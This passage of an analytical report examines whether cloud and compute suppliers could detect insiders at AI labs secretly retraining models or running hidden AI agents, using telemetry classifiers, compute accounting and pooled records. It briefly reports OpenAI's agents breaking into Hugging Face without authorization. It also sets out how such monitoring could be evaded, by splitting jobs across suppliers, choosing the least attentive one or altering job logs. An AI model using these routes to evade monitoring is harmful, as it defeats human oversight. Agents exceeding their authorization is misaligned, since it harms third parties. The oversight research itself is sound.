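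| Machine readings | How hard each chip is working, how fast it moves data to and from memory | Some owners do | The kind of job on each chip |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No | What the job is for |

The identity layer helps least, because an insider acts under the lab's own name. Login records look more useful, but at a large lab they probably wouldn't show which employee submitted a job. Employees there probably hand most jobs to a scheduling program, which starts them on whatever machines are free, so the owner would see the same account making every request.

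Billing records are much harder to falsify because the compute owner produces them. For short rentals, they can be accurate to the second. Cloud companies also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so a stolen model might show up as a large outgoing transfer. But labs copy models between sites all the time, and the owner would have little reason to question one more copy.

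A compute owner can use network traffic to tell which servers are working together, because servers that share a job exchange data constantly. If a team secretly retrained a model on 800 servers, the owner could identify those servers as one large group. An executive who ran hundreds of copies of a finished model might not create such a group, since each copy needs only a few servers and the copies exchange little data with one another.

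Readings from inside each machine are more detailed, but the owner usually needs its own software on the machine to collect them. Cloud companies design their services so that they normally cannot keep or inspect the customer's code and data. Those would contain the best evidence of a plot, such as an executive's instructions to secret AI agents or the examples a team uses to teach a model a hidden loyalty.

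Labs already worry about what suppliers can learn from the other layers. Forlini reports that Anthropic's warning to investors about its rival suppliers includes the risk that they "gain insight" into how much compute it needs. A supplier could learn a good deal about that from billing and cluster readings alone. A rival would value this information, but it describes the company as a whole and would not show which employee was using the machines at a given time, or why.

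### Working out the kind of job

Workload classification uses readings from a machine to judge what kind of job it is doing. Heim and colleagues suggest that a compute owner could start by listing the hardware it offers that is powerful enough for frontier models, which may be only a few types of cluster. The owner then gathers readings from those clusters while they run jobs it has already identified, such as training a known model. It uses these examples to work out rules for telling kinds of job apart, either by hand or by training a program, called a classifier, to find them.

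After that, it can check real customers by verifying who they are, asking what they will use the cluster for, and running the classifier on the readings. If the result is unclear or contradicts the customer's answer, somebody investigates.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, send data between servers in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet while it ran. Serving a model to the public usually looks different, because requests arrive from outside and the load rises and falls with demand.

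Heim and colleagues judged that an owner could probably recognize large-scale training and inference. That does not cover secretly retraining a finished model on a smaller set of data, which they would call enhancement. The evidence was also thin. Classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart, but in most of the studies the researchers had run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

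Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they were to practical use. Billing records and, for customers who cooperate, workload classification received the top rating, "currently deployable", although each company's billing records cover only its own machines. Ansari was more doubtful about power readings on their own, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run, and no published study had measured how often such readings raise false alarms. The resemblance to climate simulations matters less where a frontier lab is the only customer, because the owner then has to tell one AI job from another.

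### A test on 1,404 runs

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (June 2026) ran a more demanding test to see whether very simple readings are enough to tell if a chip is training a model. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia's chips supply automatically: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the machine. These readings do not expose the customer's code or data, and collecting them does not slow the job down.

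Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centers. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other jobs, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees, which each vote on whether a 30-second stretch of readings comes from training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It correctly identified 98.9% of the stretches that were training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that were not. It did almost as well with only five seconds of readings. Rahman and Tajdari also left each GPU model out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy stayed above 99% for every model.

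Training is easy to recognize because it takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. To answer a question, a model processes the text in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The difference affects power, memory and temperature together. Disguised training is harder to spot, and the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of it when tested on the most difficult disguises without prior exposure to them.

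These results improve the odds of catching a secret retraining job, since the test included adjusting finished models as well as training from scratch. But no run used more than eight GPUs, and a frontier lab's jobs can use thousands. The test also did not cover chips from other makers. According to Forlini, Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. An owner would need different readings and new examples for those chips.

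Training and inference are also less distinct inside a lab than in the test. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train current models, the model runs inference to attempt a task many times, and the lab then adjusts the weights according to the results.

A compute owner would also have to decide how readily the classifier should raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss less. They expect a cloud company to prefer fewer false alarms, even if it misses more, because each one bothers a legitimate customer. If they are right, an owner left to choose its own setting would catch fewer insiders than one would expect from the published figures.

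### Could an owner tell which model is running?

Detecting training would not expose an executive who secretly runs copies of an unreleased model, because running a model involves no training. Knowing which model the machines are running would be more useful. If a site were supposed to serve only public models, the compute owner would have reason to ask about an unfamiliar one.

A method called WAVE can tell different types of inference apart with 87% to 93% accuracy, according to Rahman and Tajdari. But it depends on a debugging tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so no compute owner could leave it on. Rahman and Tajdari also cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

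None of this shows that a compute owner could tell an unreleased model from its predecessor. A lab's successive models may be built in much the same way and differ mainly in their weights, which these measurements do not capture. And because labs routinely use new models internally before release, an owner that recognized one would learn only that the lab was working on its next product.

### Working out how much computing a job used

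Compute accounting measures how much work a customer does, not what kind. The simplest method needs only the billing records. The owner multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and by the time the customer had them to find the most computing the customer could have done. Chips never reach their top speed for long, so the owner then multiplies by the share it expects them to achieve, perhaps a third. At that share, 10,000 H100s working for 30 days would perform roughly 9 × 10^24 operations.

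An owner with readings from the machines can better estimate how much computation a lab has done. Chips have built-in counters for the instructions they carry out, and the flow of data to and from memory provides a second estimate. Power draw provides a rougher estimate because it does not rise in proportion to the computation. Heim and colleagues recommend combining several of these measurements, since each provides little information alone.

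Accounting is more useful when combined with classification. A customer with 10,000 chips might use them for one large training run, several small ones, or serving a finished model, and the total compute could be the same in all three cases. If the owner also knows what kind of job each group of chips was doing, it can divide the total among the jobs.

The amount of computing used for inference depends on how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. A compute owner could work out the number of copies from this amount only if it knew how much computing each copy needed, which it would have to learn from the lab.

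### An insider with 6,500 GPUs

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX provides real numbers for trying these methods. SpaceX's final share prospectus of June 2026 listed a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the same price. The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but the June terms are easier to use because they include both a price and a number of GPUs.

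Suppose an insider at Anthropic takes 2% of these GPUs, or 6,500, for 30 days. That is 4.68 million GPU-hours, and 2% of the monthly fee is $25 million. Few employees could spend that much without somebody asking why, but Anthropic pays SpaceX a flat fee, so the insider's use would not change the bill.

SpaceX might detect the insider's work from its electricity use. The newsletter robonomics estimated in *SpaceX* that the 325,000 GPUs would draw about 590 megawatts, which makes the insider's share about 12 megawatts. If the insider's GPUs had been idle, SpaceX could in principle see the increase. If the insider took them from another project, which seems more likely when compute is scarce, the total would hardly change. Even the full 12 megawatts would be only 2% of the total, and ordinary variation in a lab's work could easily hide it.

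Compute accounting would not raise an alarm either. If each GPU ran at a third of an H100's top speed, the insider would get about 6 × 10^24 operations in the month. That is about 6% of the 10^26 operations at which American developers once had to report a training run, so even a system built to enforce that rule would not flag it.

Suppose SpaceX ran Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on all 325,000 GPUs while every one of them was doing inference. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would flag about 9,900 of them at any moment, more than the 6,500 the insider took. If those 6,500 were secretly retraining a model while the rest did inference, the classifier would correctly flag about 6,400 of them. It would also flag about 9,700 GPUs that were doing inference, so six out of ten flags would be wrong.

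Repeated readings help a lot here, because a chip that is training keeps looking like it is training. Over an hour, the classifier would make 120 readings of 30 seconds each. It would flag a typical GPU doing inference in about four of them, and one doing training in about 119. SpaceX could ignore every GPU with fewer than 60 flags and be left with almost exactly the 6,500 that are training.

This works only if the classifier's mistakes are random. If it confuses a particular inference program with training, it will probably do so on every GPU running that program, for as long as the program runs. SpaceX would then see the same 9,900 false alarms after an hour as after 30 seconds. SpaceX could fix this by giving the classifier examples of the program, but it would have to ask Anthropic what the program was and rely on an honest answer.

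The readings at least take up little storage. Nine readings a second from each of 325,000 GPUs come to about 2.9 million a second. At four bytes each, a day's readings would fill roughly one terabyte, which is very little for a data center, so an owner could keep years of them. This matters because the first sign of a plot may come from somewhere else. If a whistleblower came forward in December about something that happened in June, an owner that had kept its readings could still check which machines were training in June.

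### Authorized and unauthorized use

Even a classifier that never made a mistake could not tell authorized from unauthorized use. It would correctly label the work on the insider's 6,500 GPUs as inference if they were running copies of an unreleased model, or as training if they were retraining a model. But many other Anthropic employees do both kinds of work every day with permission. Whether a job is authorized depends on the lab's rules and on who approved it, so an authorized job and an unauthorized one can be physically identical, down to the program.

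The owner would need something to compare its readings with, such as a list of approved jobs. A simpler option would be a rule for a whole site. If Anthropic told SpaceX that it would use one building only to serve customers, any training there would be suspicious, and a way to detect training would become valuable. The rule would help against a team that retrained a model in that building, but not against an executive's secret copies of a model, since they would be doing inference like everything else there. Somebody honest at the lab would have to set the rule and keep it up to date.

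If a cloud company had engineers working inside the lab, they might notice things that instruments cannot detect. For example, one of them might wonder why a project with thousands of GPUs had no researchers. But this depends on who is present, and an insider may be able to decide that.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI's authorization. Hugging Face's staff and AI detected the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Neither discovery came from a compute owner, although an owner might have noticed something without announcing it.

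### How the view narrows

In an ordinary cloud, the owner's software runs underneath the customer's and could often read its memory, so the customer's privacy depends partly on the owner's promise not to look. Confidential computing uses hardware to make much of that promise unnecessary. A protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, keeps the customer's program and data unreadable to the machine's operator even while the program is running. Nvidia's H100 and data center processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that cloud companies were increasingly offering it.

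With confidential computing, an owner would keep its billing records and any power and network readings it takes outside the machine. It might lose some readings from inside the chip, because detailed measurements can reveal clues about the data. The greatest loss would come after someone had raised the alarm. An owner that received a court order might be able to copy an insider's programs from ordinary machines and hand them over, but under confidential computing it would have nothing readable to copy. Investigators would have to get the programs from the lab.

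The same hardware could also let the compute owner see more. A chip with a trusted execution environment can produce a signed statement about the program it is running, and the customer can share that statement without revealing the program. Heim and colleagues suggest that a lab could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test or did not use certain data in training. Signed statements might also help guard against insiders. A lab's board could approve a list of programs and arrange for the compute owner to receive a statement for every job, so that the owner could spot any program not on the list.

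One weakness of that plan is that the customer decides what to share, and the insider may be the person who decides for the lab. Another is that an approved program can also do unapproved work, since the software that serves a model to the public would serve an executive's secret agents just as well. In 2024 the techniques were still unproven in commercial use, according to Heim and colleagues. Making the reports hard to tamper with is a further engineering problem.

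A compute owner sees less of a lab's work when the lab leases a whole site, even without special hardware. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In a data center shared by many customers, the owner decides which machines each customer gets, and every change leaves a record. A lab that leases the whole building divides the machines among its own projects, so the owner's billing record is a single line covering all of the GPUs for the month.

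When one lab is the only tenant in a building, the owner doesn't have to work out whose job is drawing the power. But the building's electricity meter measures only the combined use of all the lab's projects. To separate them, the owner needs readings from individual racks or machines, and it may have less access to those than in an ordinary cloud. Software on the machine normally has to collect the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. If the lab controls that software, the owner has to either trust the lab to pass the readings on unaltered or rely on its own power meters and network equipment.

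The owner also loses routine occasions to ask questions. In a shared cloud, an insider who wanted another thousand GPUs might have to request them from the cloud company, whose staff would check whether they were available and who was paying. At Colossus 1, the insider could take them from another Anthropic project without anyone at SpaceX having to do anything.

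## What each supplier can see when a lab uses several

Anthropic uses machines owned by at least four companies, including SpaceX, and OpenAI has more suppliers. Even a supplier that understood everything on its own machines would know only part of what the lab was doing.

### Who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies publish different kinds of sums for these deals. Some are minimums, which the lab owes even if it leaves the machines idle. Others are ceilings, the most the lab could spend if the supplier delivers everything and the deal runs to its end. Some headline figures reflect only plans for sites or chips that do not exist yet.

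Anthropic's share filing makes it possible to distinguish these, as *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) does. Anthropic amended the filing on November 2, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the new minimums. Google's had risen from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. OpenAI has no public filing, so its figures come from suppliers' filings and company announcements, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) adds up. Those documents do not make clear how much of $688 billion in contracts OpenAI must pay unconditionally.

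| Lab | Supplier | Sum | Kind of figure | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Minimum | 5 GW of TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Minimum | Up to 5 GW |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Minimum | – |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Ceiling | 300 MW at Colossus 1, and part of Colossus II |
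| Anthropic | Google and others, for more TPUs in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | Estimate | – |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Signed, firmness unknown | 824 MW at Abilene |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed, firmness unknown | – |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | Signed, firmness unknown | – |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Signed, partly cancelable | 750 MW from Cerebras |
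| OpenAI | TensorWave | Undisclosed | Signed, delivery from 2027 | 457 MW |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | – | Lease, largely a plan | 10 GW |

The gigawatt figures for Amazon and Google come from Anthropic's announcement of a funding round, as summarized in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The figure for Colossus 1 comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. OpenAI's $138 billion with Amazon is AIStockWire's total for Amazon minus Anthropic's minimum. OpenAI originally announced a $38 billion deal with Amazon, so later agreements presumably make up the rest. The campus described in Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) would draw about five times as much power as all of OpenAI's machines did at the end of 2025, so most of it must still be to come.

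The table omits two kinds of deal because they are not cloud supply. OpenAI has agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and has a preliminary agreement with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware*. Someone still has to house and run these chips. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that TensorWave, a small cloud company, will do this for some of the AMD chips. Adding TensorWave's 457 megawatts to AMD's 6 gigawatts would therefore count the same chips twice.

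Even the names of OpenAI's suppliers are uncertain. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* includes Google's cloud among the major ones, but OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* leaves Google out of its list. An auditor trying to contact every company that runs machines for OpenAI could not get a reliable list from public sources.

Spending gives a rough idea of how Anthropic's work is divided among its suppliers. Sean calculates that if Anthropic spent the minimum on each contract evenly over its term, it would pay Google about $16.5 billion a year, Amazon $11.0 billion and Microsoft $6.7 billion. SpaceX's price at full delivery would be about $37 billion a year. On those figures, SpaceX would host a little over half of Anthropic's work with the four suppliers, and Microsoft less than a tenth. The real division could be quite different, since Anthropic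 may exceed its minimums and a dollar buys more computing on some chips than on others.

### How work moves between them

Forlini reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls the software that decides where its jobs run a "proprietary orchestration layer" and says it took "years of significant investment". Such software is hard to build partly because chips from different makers need different versions of a program. Code tuned for an Nvidia GPU will not run well on Google's TPUs, and may not run at all, until someone adapts it.

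Anthropic has not published the details, but software of this kind usually works as follows. An employee or another program submits a job, stating which model and how many chips it needs and how urgent it is. The software looks up which chips have a working version of the job's program, where machines are free, and what those machines cost. It picks a site, copies the model there if necessary, starts the job and logs it. If machines fail or customers suddenly need the capacity, it can pause the job and restart it somewhere else.

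A research job might therefore run on Amazon's chips on Monday and on Google's on Wednesday. Amazon could see some of its machines go idle and Google could see some of its machines become busy, but neither could connect the two events. Only Anthropic's log connects them, so an insider who could alter the log could alter the only record of Anthropic's work as a whole.

OpenAI also matches work to suppliers. It says that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different mixes of chips, networks and power, and that no single supplier is best at everything. This could make some secret work slightly easier for a supplier to notice. If its machines normally only answer users' questions, secret retraining would look out of place there, though secretly run agents would not.

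A supplier would struggle to judge how much compute use is normal for Anthropic from the company's public business, such as its customer growth, because most of its computing doesn't serve customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. A supplier should therefore expect to see a large amount of work that isn't for customers.

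Outsiders can estimate a lab's total capacity, but not accurately enough to help. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on a power total that OpenAI disclosed, and it is less certain about Anthropic. Such estimates count the machines a lab has without showing which jobs they are running.

### A task that takes a tenth of the lab's machines

Suppose a lab uses 1 million H100-equivalents, split evenly among four suppliers, and an executive's secret agents take up 100,000 of them. Three suppliers are big clouds that each run 2 million H100-equivalents across all their customers. The fourth runs a site for this lab alone.

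If the software spreads the agents evenly, each supplier gets 25,000. That is 1.25% of everything each of the big clouds runs, which is easy to overlook. But spreading the task has not reduced its share of the lab's own account, which is still 10% (25,000 of 250,000). At the fourth site, the lab's account is the whole load, so the agents are 10% of everything the site runs.

Splitting a project among suppliers makes each supplier's share smaller. A cloud company that asked about any project using more than 50,000 H100-equivalents would have asked about the full 100,000, but not about a share of 25,000.

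The executive could also send all the agents to one supplier, where they would fill 40% of the lab's machines. A supplier that compared the lab's projects with an approved list would almost certainly notice them, so the executive would presumably choose one that doesn't. The fourth site might be suitable, because an owner that has leased out a whole site may have little information about its use except power meter readings. The other three suppliers would find nothing, however carefully they checked, because none of the agents would be on their machines.

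This depends on the insider controlling where jobs run. An engineer who can submit jobs but cannot override the software that assigns them to sites has to accept its choice, so a careful supplier has some chance of getting the work. A chief executive, or whoever maintains the software, has more control over where jobs run.

### Adding up the pieces

Regulators face a similar problem when a developer splits up a large training run to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice researchers call compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how cloud companies could detect it.

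The method depends on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. The second and third are that these companies know who their customers are and can measure each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code. The fourth is that they report large jobs, and who ran them, to one another or to a central body. The fifth is that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. The method therefore succeeds if avoiding it would take three years or more.

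In this method, the cloud company first sorts jobs. Any job the customer declares to be training counts as training. For the rest, the company compares three measurements with limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed at which servers exchange data. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, which is a hundredth of the old American reporting threshold and low enough to pick up the parts of a divided training run.

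For every stretch of time, the method then adds together a customer's suspect jobs that ran one after another, because each could have continued from the weights the last one produced. It also adds together jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. The customer goes on a list for inspection if a total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

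Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They reasoned through the ways to divide a run but did not test the method on real jobs. Their central argument is that a disguise can only add activity. A developer can run extra programs beside training to make it look like something else, but the training still needs as much computing. Parts that run side by side also have to exchange updates, which produces large, regular bursts of traffic. The one case they identify where detection would fail is a run whose parts hardly communicate until the end, because no traffic would then connect them.

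Adding up a developer's jobs requires pooling records from every supplier. A supplier on its own can add up only the jobs it hosts, so the developer can stay below the limit at each one. Seferis and Fist describe this pooling as "only partially implemented". They consider it technically easy, since the suppliers already collect the data, and expect the main obstacles to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate. The suppliers might also start sharing voluntarily. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with code numbers to protect their privacy, though that would not hide a frontier lab, because very few companies rent a million chips.

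The method would not work as an alarm against insiders. A developer that took three years to perform 10^26 operations would average about 10^18 a second, the top speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Anthropic was using more than a thousand times as many at the end of 2025. A system with its limit near that rate would flag every frontier lab for inspection permanently. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because they expect few customers and think an unnecessary inspection costs little, but when a lab runs thousands of large jobs, an inspector would learn nothing from one more alarm.

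Secret agents also resemble the failure case because thousands of copies of a finished model have no updates to exchange, so an investigator could not use traffic between suppliers to link them. The pooled records would be more useful after a tip. If a whistleblower named one suspicious cluster and the days it was busy, an investigator could search the other suppliers' records for jobs that started and stopped at the same times.

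### Training across distant sites

Labs already split single training runs across several data centers, mainly to get enough electricity and not to hide the runs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, which is hard to get in one place. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. Newer methods often cut the communication between sites by a factor of 500.

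Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from decentralised training, in which volunteers or small firms contribute machines and nobody is in overall charge. Decentralised training has little to do with insiders at a frontier lab, who already have access to large clusters, but it uses the same methods, and experiments with scattered machines show how far those methods have advanced. Seferis and Fist called the approach unproven based on tests with models of up to 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Kryś and colleagues could cite models of 10 billion, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, checked a simulation against one of 72 billion. Frontier models are probably much larger, so the question is still open at that scale, but the lack of proof is less reassuring than it was.

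Rahman also describes work on joining bigger sites, including a method Google researchers published in 2026 that can use different types of chip in one run and keep going when some hardware fails. Sevilla and Troynikov had earlier calculated that it was technically feasible to connect 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and train one model on all of them. A lab could in principle use such methods to run one job on several suppliers' machines at once.

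Rahman concludes that training on dispersed hardware could defeat regulations that target only large clusters, although it wastes a good deal of computing. He recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, examining financial records, and making owners register smaller clusters. Kryś and colleagues think that the amount of data a site exchanges, and with which addresses, might reveal a training run split between clouds, but that detecting one will be hard unless cloud providers share information. They also thought that neither customer checks nor job monitoring was developing fast enough.

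An insider who secretly retrains a finished model has little need to train across several sites, because the job fits in one building, but a lab's use of several sites still affects the check indirectly. Seferis and Fist would treat a training job that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious, because training normally stays inside its cluster. For a lab that trains across sites, the same traffic is routine. A supplier hosting one of the sites would see regular bursts of data going to another company's building and would have to take the lab's word for what was at the other end.

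### Independence and the complete view

A lab has good reasons to use several suppliers anyway. Jon Peddie Research's *Can OpenAI use Trainium chips if it agreed to use Nvidia chips* argues that spreading the work protects OpenAI against delays and keeps any one vendor from controlling all its compute. Using several suppliers also weakens any threat a compute owner could make, since the owner could switch off only part of the lab's compute.

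More suppliers also mean more people outside the lab who might notice something. If the 100,000 secret agents in the earlier example are spread evenly over four suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 10% chance of noticing its part, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A single supplier that saw all the agents would need about a one-in-three chance of recognizing them to do as well.

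That figure is probably too high. The suppliers use similar instruments, and the lab would give them all the same explanation, so if one is satisfied, the others probably will be too. If all four always reach the same verdict, the chance falls back to 10%. It could fall further if the executive places everything with the least attentive supplier, since the other three would then see none of it.

Now suppose that the suppliers may not discuss the lab with one another. This is realistic, since a cloud company that revealed one customer's affairs to a competitor would lose customers. Part of the advantage of extra witnesses remains, because a supplier that notices something odd can still ask the lab about it without seeing anyone else's records. If one oddity is enough to make a supplier ask, the chance is still 34%.

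The ban matters when a single oddity is too weak to make a supplier ask about it. Suppose a supplier would raise the matter only if it knew that another had noticed the same thing. Assuming again that their chances of noticing are independent, at least two of the four would notice in about 5% of cases, but they couldn't tell each other, so none would ask. The ban would also keep suppliers from catching a simple lie. The executive could tell Google that its machines were doing a small part of an approved project based at Amazon, and tell Amazon that the project was based at Google. The two companies could expose this with one phone call if they were allowed to compare what they had been told.

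A single supplier could understand the lab's work more easily, but the lab would depend on it completely, and the supplier's managers might be the ones to worry about. Adding suppliers makes a lab less dependent on each one, but also makes its work harder for any of them to understand.

The lab itself could largely avoid this choice, because each supplier can give a customer its own records without breaching confidentiality. A board that suspected the executive could ask all four suppliers for the lab's records and combine them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would learn nothing about one another's business. The board would need a full list of suppliers, though, including any that the executive had hired without telling it.

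It would also be safer for the board to count chip-hours than operations. Converting the records into operations requires guessing how hard the chips were working, and changing that guess from 30% of top speed to 40% raises the total by a third, more than enough to hide a task that is a tenth of it. If Google's records show 250,000 chips in use all week and the lab's log accounts for only 225,000, the board can ask what the other 25,000 were used for.

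## Whether compute owners have reason to police their customers

A board that suspected one of its executives would have a strong reason to check the suppliers' records, but the suppliers have much less reason to check them. Looking for misconduct by insiders costs money and annoys the customer, and a supplier that found it might have to stop serving a lab that pays it billions of dollars a year.

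### Rent that does not depend on use

Sean reports that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Anthropic must make these payments "regardless of actual usage", according to the October version of its share filing, quoted by Zinner.

Cloud companies watch ordinary accounts for sudden jumps in use because they could end up bearing the loss. A customer whose use rises tenfold overnight may be unable to pay the bill. Or a thief may have stolen the customer's password, in which case the customer will probably refuse to pay.

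A minimum payment removes most of a compute owner's financial reason to police its customers. Suppose a lab owes Amazon $1 billion a month for a set of machines and its staff keep 90% of them busy. If an executive secretly runs AI agents on the other 10%, Amazon still receives $1 billion. If the lab is spending more than its minimum, the agents might increase Amazon's revenue. Amazon would still need to add up the lab's spending, but the total wouldn't depend on what the spending was for.

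SpaceX has more reason to police waste by its own staff than by its customers. According to *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), Elon Musk has told SpaceX engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offense, because Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent the same chips. But SpaceX loses nothing if somebody at Anthropic wastes chips that Anthropic has already rented.

Fixed payments make it safer for a supplier to question a customer. Anthropic can end its cloud agreement with Google early only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so Anthropic could not leave just because it resented an inquiry. Google would be risking future orders, but not the $121.3 billion Anthropic has already committed to pay. Cutting off Anthropic's access to the machines would be riskier, because a court might decide that Google had acted on too little evidence and was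 itself in breach, which could free Anthropic from the remaining payments.

But suppliers have a large incentive to protect future orders, since a reputation for asking awkward questions might lose them the next contract. Anthropic's total obligations, mostly for computing, rose from $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing to $900.9 billion in the next version eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

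### Suppliers that own part of the lab

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. Zinner reports that under agreements signed in March and April, Google bought about $10 billion in shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. Amazon's money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets computing capacity targets, while Google's depends partly on revenue targets. Both arrangements reward Anthropic for growing, and none of the conditions Zinner describes concerns how Anthropic uses the computers.

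Amazon's shares in Anthropic may matter more to it than Anthropic's payments for compute. In June, Fortune put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion. Amazon's agreement limits its stake to 12%, and the stake must be close to that limit, because some of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic could not convert into shares without exceeding it. A 12% stake at that valuation would be worth about $116 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over ten years. A scandal that reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon about $11.6 billion on paper, slightly more than a year's minimum payments.

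A supplier with a financial stake in a lab has a reason to watch for misconduct by insiders, since catching it early would protect the investment. But once the supplier has found something, the same stake gives it a reason to keep quiet. The natural compromise would be to tell the lab's management privately, which would be a mistake if management was responsible.

The suppliers also could not use their shares to replace Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its business partners mainly hold shares without votes. After the public offering, a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust will generally choose most of the directors. The suppliers would have a lot of money at stake, but their main source of influence would be their control of the machines.

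A scandal could also threaten Anthropic's payments to its compute suppliers, because its customers can leave much more easily than it can leave those suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or quit with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In the short run, Anthropic could still pay. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what it owes in the 12 months after September.

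Lenders have a similar interest in avoiding trouble. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and finances the rent with $42 billion of notes (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash, so Broadcom will want Anthropic to stay financially healthy for years, though it probably sees little of what runs on the equipment.

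Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models to use themselves or put in their products. If one of them disconnected Anthropic, it might have to explain to thousands of its own customers why Claude had stopped working.

### How much SpaceX depends on rent

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year, roughly 4% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. SpaceX depends on Anthropic much more heavily. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November New York Times report that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting computers to Anthropic and Google.

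SpaceX's filings do not confirm this for the third quarter of 2026, the latest they cover. A single "Customer B" supplied about $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of the quarter's $14.6 billion in revenue. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, citing an unnamed source. Cape Fear Advisors finds that the amount fits Anthropic's contract, but notes that no SpaceX filing since the company's June prospectus names Anthropic.

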